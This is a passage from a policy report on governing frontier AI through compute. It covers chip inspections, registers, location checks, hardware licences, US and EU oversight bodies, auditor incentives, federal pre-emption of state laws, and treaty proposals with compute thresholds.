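Inspectors can catch a large run by examining a small share of the chips. Suppose 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each chip stores a hash every ten days on average. After a month, about 95% of the chips have stored at least one. An inspector who examines 240 chips at random then has a 90% chance of finding evidence, however many chips the company owns.

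A training run of a given size is harder to detect when there are more chips in the world. Shavit calculated that detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. With 50 million chips, it would take five times as many inspections. The estimate applies only to runs at least twice the permitted size, because a hash stored before a run passes the limit does not show that the run broke it.

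Recomputation is also practical, at least for honest developers. If the developer of the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier example saved a thousand checkpoints, 1,000 H100s could re-run ten of the stretches between them in about two weeks. But if the developer had faked 5% of the stretches, ten checks would miss all the fakes 60% of the time. A 90% chance of catching at least one would require 45 checks, which would take about nine weeks.

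The weakest part of the design is the test for forged transcripts. Hardware varies slightly, so repeating a run never gives exactly the same numbers, and inspectors have to accept a near match. Researchers have already fooled an early version of the method, and a government might spend more on a forgery than on the original training. Shavit suggests making developers register their data and settings before a run starts, when they cannot know what weights it will produce. That works poorly for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

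Some chips would also have to be exempt, because scientists use the same hardware for jobs such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Under this design, inspectors can verify as compliant only the chips that the owner lets them monitor.

### Registers and surprise inspections

Random sampling requires a list of chips to sample from. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced chips in 2023, so governments could count the chips at the factory and then record each sale in a register. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, which would also reveal secret resales.

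*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) assesses twenty hardware mechanisms on the same four-point scale as Ansari's later study of models in use. It rates physical inspections as deployable now and a chip register as a near-term project.

Inspections need to be unannounced. The Chip Security Act, one of the export measures in the American defence bill, lists "periodic" audits among the acceptable safeguards. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique of the version that a House committee passed in March, objects that owners could move incriminating hardware before a scheduled visit. Under the START arms-control treaties, Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random because it could check American ones in return.

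Electricity use and heat can reveal a data centre that nobody has registered, but not necessarily whether it is training AI, since a climate simulation may draw as much power as a training run. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests at cooperative data centres. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who disguises the work.

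### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are the part of this technology closest to being required by law. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network also causes delays.

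IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that this method would be harder to fool than GPS and, though less precise, precise enough for export controls. On recent chips, it needs only new software. According to Ansari, the same research estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious and expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It recommends using location checks and following up suspicious results with physical inspections. It also warns that the shortcomings of these checks have received too little attention.

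Location checks reveal little about who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or, as Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* suggests, training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The checks can therefore help enforce the ban on smuggling but not the November rule on rentals.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

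On 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software had been optional. It estimates a chip's location from signal delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites.

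This largely settles whether tracking is possible, but not whether it will catch smugglers. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted hardware already in China implies about a million chips, ten times as many as the software covers. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from the internet so that it stops reporting, and the missing reports help investigators only if someone is required to explain them.

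The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among inspections, statements by the owners and location signals. Allowing several options could let companies settle for the weakest, but CSET favours starting this way so that companies can try different methods before the government picks the best. The deadline seems realistic, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that could be in place in about a year.

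### Sealed logs, meters and expiring licences

Checking what a chip has computed takes more than new software, because the chip's owner can physically attack it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid paperwork will mostly look for software flaws, many of which existing security features can deal with. A well-funded criminal group could also extract a chip's secret key by measuring its power use. A government laboratory could open the chip and rewire it, but doing that to thousands of chips would be too slow to be practical. A government would do better to tamper with the chip's design or manufacturing so that every chip had the same hidden flaw.

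Ansari concludes that governments do not need tamper-proof hardware as long as tampering leaves marks an inspector can find later, much as the IAEA relies on detecting violations.

Sealed logs would build on trusted execution environments, a feature of some of today's chips that can prove to an outsider what code ran on them. Companies designed these environments to protect cloud customers from one another, not to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory. In April, Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run.

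A compute meter would count the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers use them to find faults and the owner can access them through the firmware, so they would work only if the company cooperated. One stronger design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it checks everything that goes in or out of the AI chip. This could slow the chip down, but nobody has published figures on how much. Another design spreads about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each with some 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects that protecting each circuit against attack would take more. Even a perfect meter would have to be linked to others, because nobody could tell from a thousand separate counts whether the chips worked on one model or a thousand.

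The same circuits could enforce a licence. The chip would work only while it held a valid digital permit, which would expire after a set time or amount of computing. In one version, a chip whose permit has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already uses similar technology to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A more ambitious idea would require several governments to sign before a large training run could start, like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

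### What is ready

The ratings show how far these ideas are from use.

| Mechanism | What it could establish | Ansari's rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Currently deployable | Takes many people and gives only occasional snapshots |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Near-term | Chips already sold |
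| Location check in software | That a chip is near a known server | Near-term | Does not show who uses it |
| Sealed log of the code a chip ran | What kind of job it was | Requires R&D | Jobs on thousands of chips |
| Compute meter | How many operations a chip performed | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | That a recorded run produced a given model | Requires R&D | Forged transcripts |
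| Licence that expires | That the chip still has permission to run | Requires R&D | Other countries' consent |
| Joint approval of training runs | That several governments agreed to a run | Speculative | No prototype |

A government can regulate its own companies using the checks at the top of the table and cloud providers' records. A treaty between rivals would also need many of the checks lower down, because neither side would trust records that the other controls. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research instead of passing laws that assume it has succeeded. The ratings are one person's interpretation of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

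### Whether the hardware would arrive in time

Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop security mechanisms for their chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had started when the study appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and the spring of 2034.

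The second wait is long because old chips keep working. If the world's computing power doubled every year and nobody retired a chip, chips made before the change would still provide a sixteenth of the total after four years, and their absolute power would not have fallen. A hundred thousand unregistered H100s, networked together, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The stock of old chips therefore sets a minimum size for the runs that inspectors can reliably detect. Fortunately, the largest runs, which are probably the most worrying, keep growing.

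Ansari compares this timetable with the period in which a few companies in the United States and allied countries make nearly all the best chips. During that period, a handful of governments can insist on new security features. Afterwards, a country that dislikes those features can buy or make chips without them. Ansari guesses that the period could end by about 2032 if things go badly and by about 2036 if they go well. Only the fastest programme would finish in time in the bad case, and only just, while even the slowest would finish about two years early in the good case.

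These dates are too rough to support firm conclusions, but they are a reason to start the research now, since doing research that proves unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than finding out in 2032 that it was needed. Distributed training could also make this approach less useful. Start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though frontier models are far larger. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a point of control and recommends relying on several layers of rules.

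Amodei and Lifland both want action well before 2031, so on this timetable any agreement on the slowdowns they discuss would have to rely on inspections, registers, location checks and existing records, without special chips.

### When other checks can stand in for hardware

Checks on a model in use can sometimes replace checks on training hardware. *Beyond Training* describes twenty mechanisms for models in use, nine of which have a hardware counterpart that could serve much the same purpose. Billing records, for example, show how much computing a customer bought, regardless of whether it was used to train a model or run one. A regulator can choose either stage if most of the relevant activity happens there and developers cannot easily move computing to the other.

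Reasoning models do not meet the second condition. They can make up for less training by making many attempts at each problem, so a check on large training runs alone would miss some dangerous models. The regulator would also need to check how models are used. Checking use alone would not be enough, because a developer could train a large model unnoticed and take the weights somewhere else to run.

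Three of the mechanisms for deployed models depend on hardware. If a cloud company promises to run a model only in Europe, for instance, an outsider can't confirm this unless the chips provide proof of their location. Other mechanisms, such as filters for dangerous answers, have no hardware counterpart, because a chip performs the same kind of arithmetic for harmless and dangerous answers.

Both kinds of check fail against a small model on a home computer, and against a government that runs a stolen model on unregistered chips. Shavit would not extend hardware checks to personal computers even if that were possible, because it would mean policing what citizens do on them.

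### Back doors, surveillance and trust

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a strong objection to remote shutdown, since anyone who stole the key that signs the permits, or found a flaw in the system, might disable many data centres at once, including ones that hospitals rely on. The objection is weaker against location checks, which send information out but do not have to accept commands, and Nvidia now requires such checks.

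If the design of the security circuits were published, foreign experts could look for back doors. Several large chip designers have agreed to use an open design called Caliptra for part of their security hardware. However, experts would still have to take apart a random sample of finished chips to find out whether the factory followed the design.

Hashes keep a model's contents secret, but a government can still see from a register of chips who has a lot of computing power, and an oppressive government could use that information to find targets. Limiting the checks to large clusters of data-centre chips would protect most people and nearly all small businesses, but it would give less protection to a large company that had fallen out with its government.

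Built-in controls also worry foreign buyers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. A country that thinks Washington can switch off its data centres has good reason to buy chips elsewhere, which would shorten the period that Ansari hopes to use. Some designers would require a majority of a group of governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. The team behind the sealed-processor design concedes that fully automatic enforcement is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

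Checks that only gather evidence would be easier to accept, provided they applied to everyone. Nvidia's tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act cover only chips outside the United States. If the United States asked China to limit its training runs, Chinese inspectors would want the same evidence about American data centres.

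## The institutions each lever needs and those that exist

The laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 require nine jobs to be done, and the table shows who does each of them in December 2026. Several domestic jobs are vacant, and no agency today could send Chinese inspectors into an American data centre or vice versa. The table lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

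| Job | Lever | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Deployment, development | CAISSI, as voluntary guidance; the European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Testing models | Deployment, development | CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute, if developers agree; the Commission can insist |
| Auditing developers | Deployment, development | Groups such as METR, by invitation; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
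| Licensing evaluators | Deployment, development | Nobody |
| Receiving reports | Deployment, development | California and the Commission; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Ordering a halt | Deployment, development | The Commission; in the US, the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Hearing appeals | All three | Ordinary courts |
| Tracking chips | Compute | The US export-control bureau, and Nvidia for some customers |
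| Inspecting abroad | Compute | Nobody, apart from Nvidia's planned visits to customers' sites |

Companies do some of this work themselves. In September, Trump asked the leading ones for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### What the government bodies can do

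CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, cannot compel developers to submit models for testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's job as making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests and helping industry write voluntary standards. The tests focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but the list omits loss of control. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its newest partners, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

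Congress gave the centre $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 570 H100s for a year and leave nothing for salaries. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $10 million roughly every two and a quarter hours. The Institute for Progress estimated that the tasks the government has assigned to the centre would cost up to $84 million. The administration has requested a third of that, $28 million, for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which was presented to NIST's advisers in June.

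The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST still posts assessments of Chinese models, and the centre has issued draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its users, with comments open until February 2027. But buyers may not find an official assessment of an American model.

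The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that they could bring the centre prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Decision-makers may also not use the findings at all, as the June order against Fable 5 suggests. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the results had little influence and that presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision among themselves.

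A House committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it couldn't stop a president from ignoring test results.

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, though the UK has far fewer frontier developers. The British government founded it as a research body, not a regulator, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Companies do give it access to powerful models, including Claude Mythos 5. The institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and any law that relies on a passed test would have to account for that.

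The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal and fine the provider. No American or British testing body has all of these powers. But a Commission order covers only the European market, so an American company could comply by withdrawing the model in Europe while still using it internally in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, is the best funded of the American bodies. Congress raised its budget by 25% to $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which cites reports that earlier underfunding contributed to chip smuggling. That budget covers every product the bureau controls, including chips. It equals about 2% of this year's server trade into China through Malaysia and Indonesia, which SemiAnalysis estimates at $11 billion. The bureau has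 strong powers over chips but no general authority to examine how an American developer trains its models.

### Auditors that developers choose and pay

Because these public bodies are small, American legislators have turned to private auditors, starting in Illinois. The state's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement goes a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

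The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to do so on the premises and without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

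The audit checks only whether the developer has published the required documents and followed its own safety framework, not whether that framework is any good. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version, so they may struggle to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure. The auditor must disclose its employees' conflicts of interest but does not have to remove those employees, and no rule expressly stops it from selling the developer other services.

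The federal FRONTIER Act, which was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the autumn (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), has a similar compliance audit. It applies to developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. For the very largest developers, the July text adds the verifiers that could trigger an emergency order. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, including those for internal use.

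The verifier's work would follow a fixed routine:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether those plans are good enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government its response, together with the verifier's opinion.

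If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance after an incident.

These are good provisions, but they may start late. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. Officials have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the duty probably wouldn't apply for at least 18 months. If nobody qualified for a licence, it would never apply. This is a real possibility, because few organisations have done this kind of work. The White House's December deadline for hiring outside auditors will show sooner whether there are enough of them.

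### Why companies might shop for a lenient verifier

Under both laws, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as the start of a competitive market. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also make them easier to pass, because verifiers propose their own methods and a developer can hire whoever is least likely to find a problem.

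The temptation to be lenient could be strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier has five clients that each pay $20 million a year, and that its licence is worth $500 million to it. If a strict report would drive one client to a rival, leniency saves the verifier $20 million a year. Leniency therefore pays unless the yearly chance of being caught and losing the licence is above 4%. Disasters big enough to expose a lax verifier will hopefully be much rarer than that.

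The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. However, the U.S. House of Representatives version makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Insurers might refuse to cover verifiers without some immunity, but this version removes much of the verifiers' financial reason to be careful.

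Repeat assessments would help more. If each developer had a one-in-ten chance every year of a second assessment by a different verifier, and that verifier caught leniency half the time, the chance of exposure would be 5%, just enough to make honesty the better choice in this example. The July text would allow the Under Secretary to order repeat assessments, but it does not require a different verifier to do them.

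A more thorough remedy would stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and a public office would assign verifiers at random and pay them a fixed fee. Economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this arrangement, combined with spot checks, on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The auditors reported much more truthfully than those hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories they audited polluted less.

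There are far fewer frontier AI companies than factories in Gujarat, and the risks of frontier AI are harder to measure than smoke. If there were only three verifiers, random assignment could well select the one that knows least about biology. Developers would also have reason to worry about a verifier that had just examined a competitor. A public office could still choose from a shortlist of qualified verifiers and rotate them every few years, which would remove most of their incentive to please the developer.

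### A government tester while developers are few

The United States has perhaps five to ten frontier AI companies, which is a tiny market for competing verifiers. With so few companies, one public body could test every important model, much as the US road-safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

A government tester would not have to worry about losing clients. It could use classified information about weapons, apply the same tests to every developer and notice when two companies had the same fault. It would also be cheap for the industry. If five developers split the Institute for Progress's $84 million, each would pay about $17 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in four hours.

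CAISI's record this year is the case against relying on a government tester. A single government tester keeps companies from shopping around for a lenient verifier, but a president can pressure it, and there is no second tester to contradict it. Government salaries also make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies want.

Testing for weapons and hacking ability requires access to secrets and expensive computers, so the government is better placed to do it while there are so few developers. Private auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which takes many hours of reading documents and interviewing staff. If Congress chose a public tester, it could protect that body with a fixed-term director, income from a levy and a duty to publish results, none of which CAISI currently has.

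### Whether Washington should override the states

Three states have passed laws regulating frontier developers, but Congress has not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states' similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. The federal bills would replace much of this state law with one set of rules, a step lawyers call pre-emption.

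In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum standards into maximum ones. The Republican Chip Roy also opposed it, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

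The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban. According to Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations.

In a statement from the Office of Representative Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, defends the bill as replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with clear and uniform rules. Only three state laws cover frontier safety so far, and they largely match. The better argument for a federal law is that it could do more. A state has no intelligence agencies to warn it about a weapon. The FRONTIER Act would also make developers report any theft of weights or loss of control, whereas the state laws require a report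 only after somebody is hurt, and its fines would accumulate daily.

Pre-emption would make any mistake in the federal law harder to repair. The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Most of this year's Claude models took less compute than that to train, so the threshold arguably needs to fall, and the states could not fill the gap until Congress acted. The federal duties to publish a framework and undergo audits also start a year after enactment, so cancelling the state laws immediately would leave a year with neither in force.

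Illinois has a better way to avoid duplication. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, including outside audits, and a developer that declares it will follow that law then satisfies the state's as well. Companies would then have only one set of paperwork. Congress could adopt the same principle by making its law a minimum. The rules would be less uniform, and a state could still pass a foolish law, but the public would not have to depend on a federal office that doesn't yet exist.

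### An inspectorate, a treaty and a joint project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an international agency that would certify countries for chip imports and, like the nuclear agency it is modelled on, share the benefits of research with its members. Belfield would build it in stages from the existing network of government AI institutes. The institutes would first test models together, then agree on safeguards at international summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres.

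Treaty proposals put more weight on a number. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare several that would regulate any model above a compute threshold. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. Assuming, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, they work out as follows:

| Threshold | Proposed by | H100s to reach it in 29 days | Rent |
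|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 1 | $1,400 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge | 100 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI | 10,000 | $14 million |

The lowest threshold would cover a student who rents one chip for a month. Inspectors could hardly check everyone who does that, and most of the models would be harmless. A threshold of 10²⁵ leaves a manageable number of developers, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review their proposed threshold at least once a year. Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months, though diplomats usually work more slowly than that.

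Some of these proposals add stricter rules for larger training runs. Bilge would allow training above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory, and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, so the ban would probably cover newer models that companies already sell. Governments would have to decide whether to withdraw or exempt them.

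Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less drastic treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The institutes are the weak point. CAISI, the American institute, cannot pause development even in its own country, so it would need a new American law before it could do so under the treaty.

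Belfield's most ambitious idea is for the United States and its allies to join with companies in a project to train frontier models at a few highly secure sites. They would start with a pilot, later absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. This would end the race among the participating companies and make model weights easier to guard. But it could intensify the race with China, which might see the project as an attempt to dominate it. The project would also need an outside inspector at least as much as a private company does, because the governments that built the models would judge their safety after investing what Belfield expects to be hundreds of billions of dollars.

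### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison holds in that both technologies depend on a few suppliers and on large, conspicuous sites. AI regulators could also borrow a useful practice from nuclear regulators, who require the operator of a power station to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests requiring one before a large training run, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

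The nuclear comparison is weaker once a dangerous model exists. A thief can send a model's weights over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium. The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but the same AI model can help one user design a vaccine and another design a virus. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for these institutions, and both have advanced since the paper appeared in 2024.

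The politics differ even more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily. An AI treaty on that model would require inspections in nearly every country except the two that train most frontier models. To be useful, it would have to begin with those two, which would make it more like the arms-control treaties in which Washington and Moscow counted each other's missiles.

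Those treaties took years to negotiate. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. To get something sooner, governments could expand the joint testing that the British and American institutes already do, and invite Chinese scientists to run the same tests on their own models. No government would have to hand over model weights or admit inspectors, and the two sides would at least learn whether they measure danger in the same way.

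## How concrete the proposals are, tested on one model

Plans for an AI inspectorate or a treaty are still mostly outlines. In 2023 that was true of nearly every idea for governing frontier AI, and people working on the subject disagreed about how much the lack of detail mattered.

### The dispute of 2023

The four-step scale of concreteness came out of an argument on an online forum. One side held that good, concrete proposals were the main thing lacking. It expected public support to grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems, but thought advocates would waste that support if they could only demand safety tests that nobody had described. Recent events seemed to support this view. Advances in AI had just alarmed the public, and the best-known demand available was a six-month pause, which this side thought deeply flawed.

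The other side replied that political support was also scarce, and that detail often comes later. Many laws start vague and leave an agency to work out the rest, and experienced drafters tend to get involved once politicians are interested. On this view, a licensing scheme or an agency modelled on the FAA was already concrete enough to campaign for.

In the same year, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published twelve ideas for American policy. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately, although experts had begun drafting most of them. By December 2026, governments had put about three into force in some form: incident reporting, security requirements and, only in Europe, mandatory testing. Congress has draft legislation on security features for chips and on developers' liability. A federal rule issued in January 2025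 controlled exports of the models themselves, but the next administration never enforced it. No American law yet requires a licence for a large cluster of chips.

Experts found it easy to agree on general ideas. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of 51 experts, about half from AI companies, on 50 practices that companies might adopt. Most respondents agreed with each of 49 practices, and 98% supported pre-release risk assessments and outside audits. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had increased agreement.

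Support was weaker for some practices that would have restricted companies more. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before release scored 1.9, compared with 1.0 for treating internal use like public release, 0.9 for notifying the state before release, and 0.6 for avoiding big jumps in capability. Legislators are now debating all three lower-scoring practices.

By 2025 some advocates thought the field had plenty of good ideas but too few people turning them into law, with at least three researchers for every advocate. Nobody had written the waiver letter that would let companies discuss safety standards without fear of antitrust suits, or worked out how much insurance a developer should carry. Drafting also exposes problems that analysis misses. When one group took a model bill to Congress, staff kept asking which department would run the new office, and the group learned that NIST did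 not want to enforce anything. Still, a field should arguably have many more ideas than drafts, because some ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful.

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In mid-September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company, and by early December the senator had introduced a licensing bill. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act went from an outline to a discussion draft in about two weeks. These examples support the view that detail quickly follows political interest, though the drafters could borrow from three years of earlier work. Political support has not been enough for Congress to enact safety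 guardrails for frontier models, even though 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### From chips to customers under present rules

This section applies the rules to the hypothetical model used earlier to explain compute thresholds. Training it takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 69 days on 20,000 chips. Suppose its developer is an American company that has $2 billion a year in AI revenue, has never trained a larger model, and wants to sell access to this one in the United States and Europe.

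If the company puts the chips in Texas, it does not have to notify any AI regulator, and no official can refuse the purchase on safety grounds. If it builds the same cluster in Malaysia, the November export rule applies, and the exporter must either get a licence or, because the buyer is American, file monthly reports. The US government would therefore know more about the company's chips in Malaysia than about those in Texas.

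Training triggers the company's first duty to notify a government. Under EU law, the company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would pass that point on its fifteenth day, but the company can calculate this in advance, so it should give notice before training starts. The notice does not give the Commission the power to stop the run. The company does not have to notify any American official, because the model uses less than half the compute threshold in California's law.

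Adding the reinforcement learning described earlier would put the total just under or just over California's threshold, depending on whether the computation used to write the model's practice answers counts. A company with $2 billion in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents only if that computation counts.

Suppose the company skips that stage and gives the model to its own engineers. No American statute requires the company to test the model first. The EU's AI Act requires it to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but the Act is much clearer about models on the market than about those a company uses only internally.

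A voluntary White House accord addresses some of these issues. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it in September, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set control standards and board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in December 2026 that the participants have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. If the invented company joined, it would have to find an auditor before those areas were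 fully defined.

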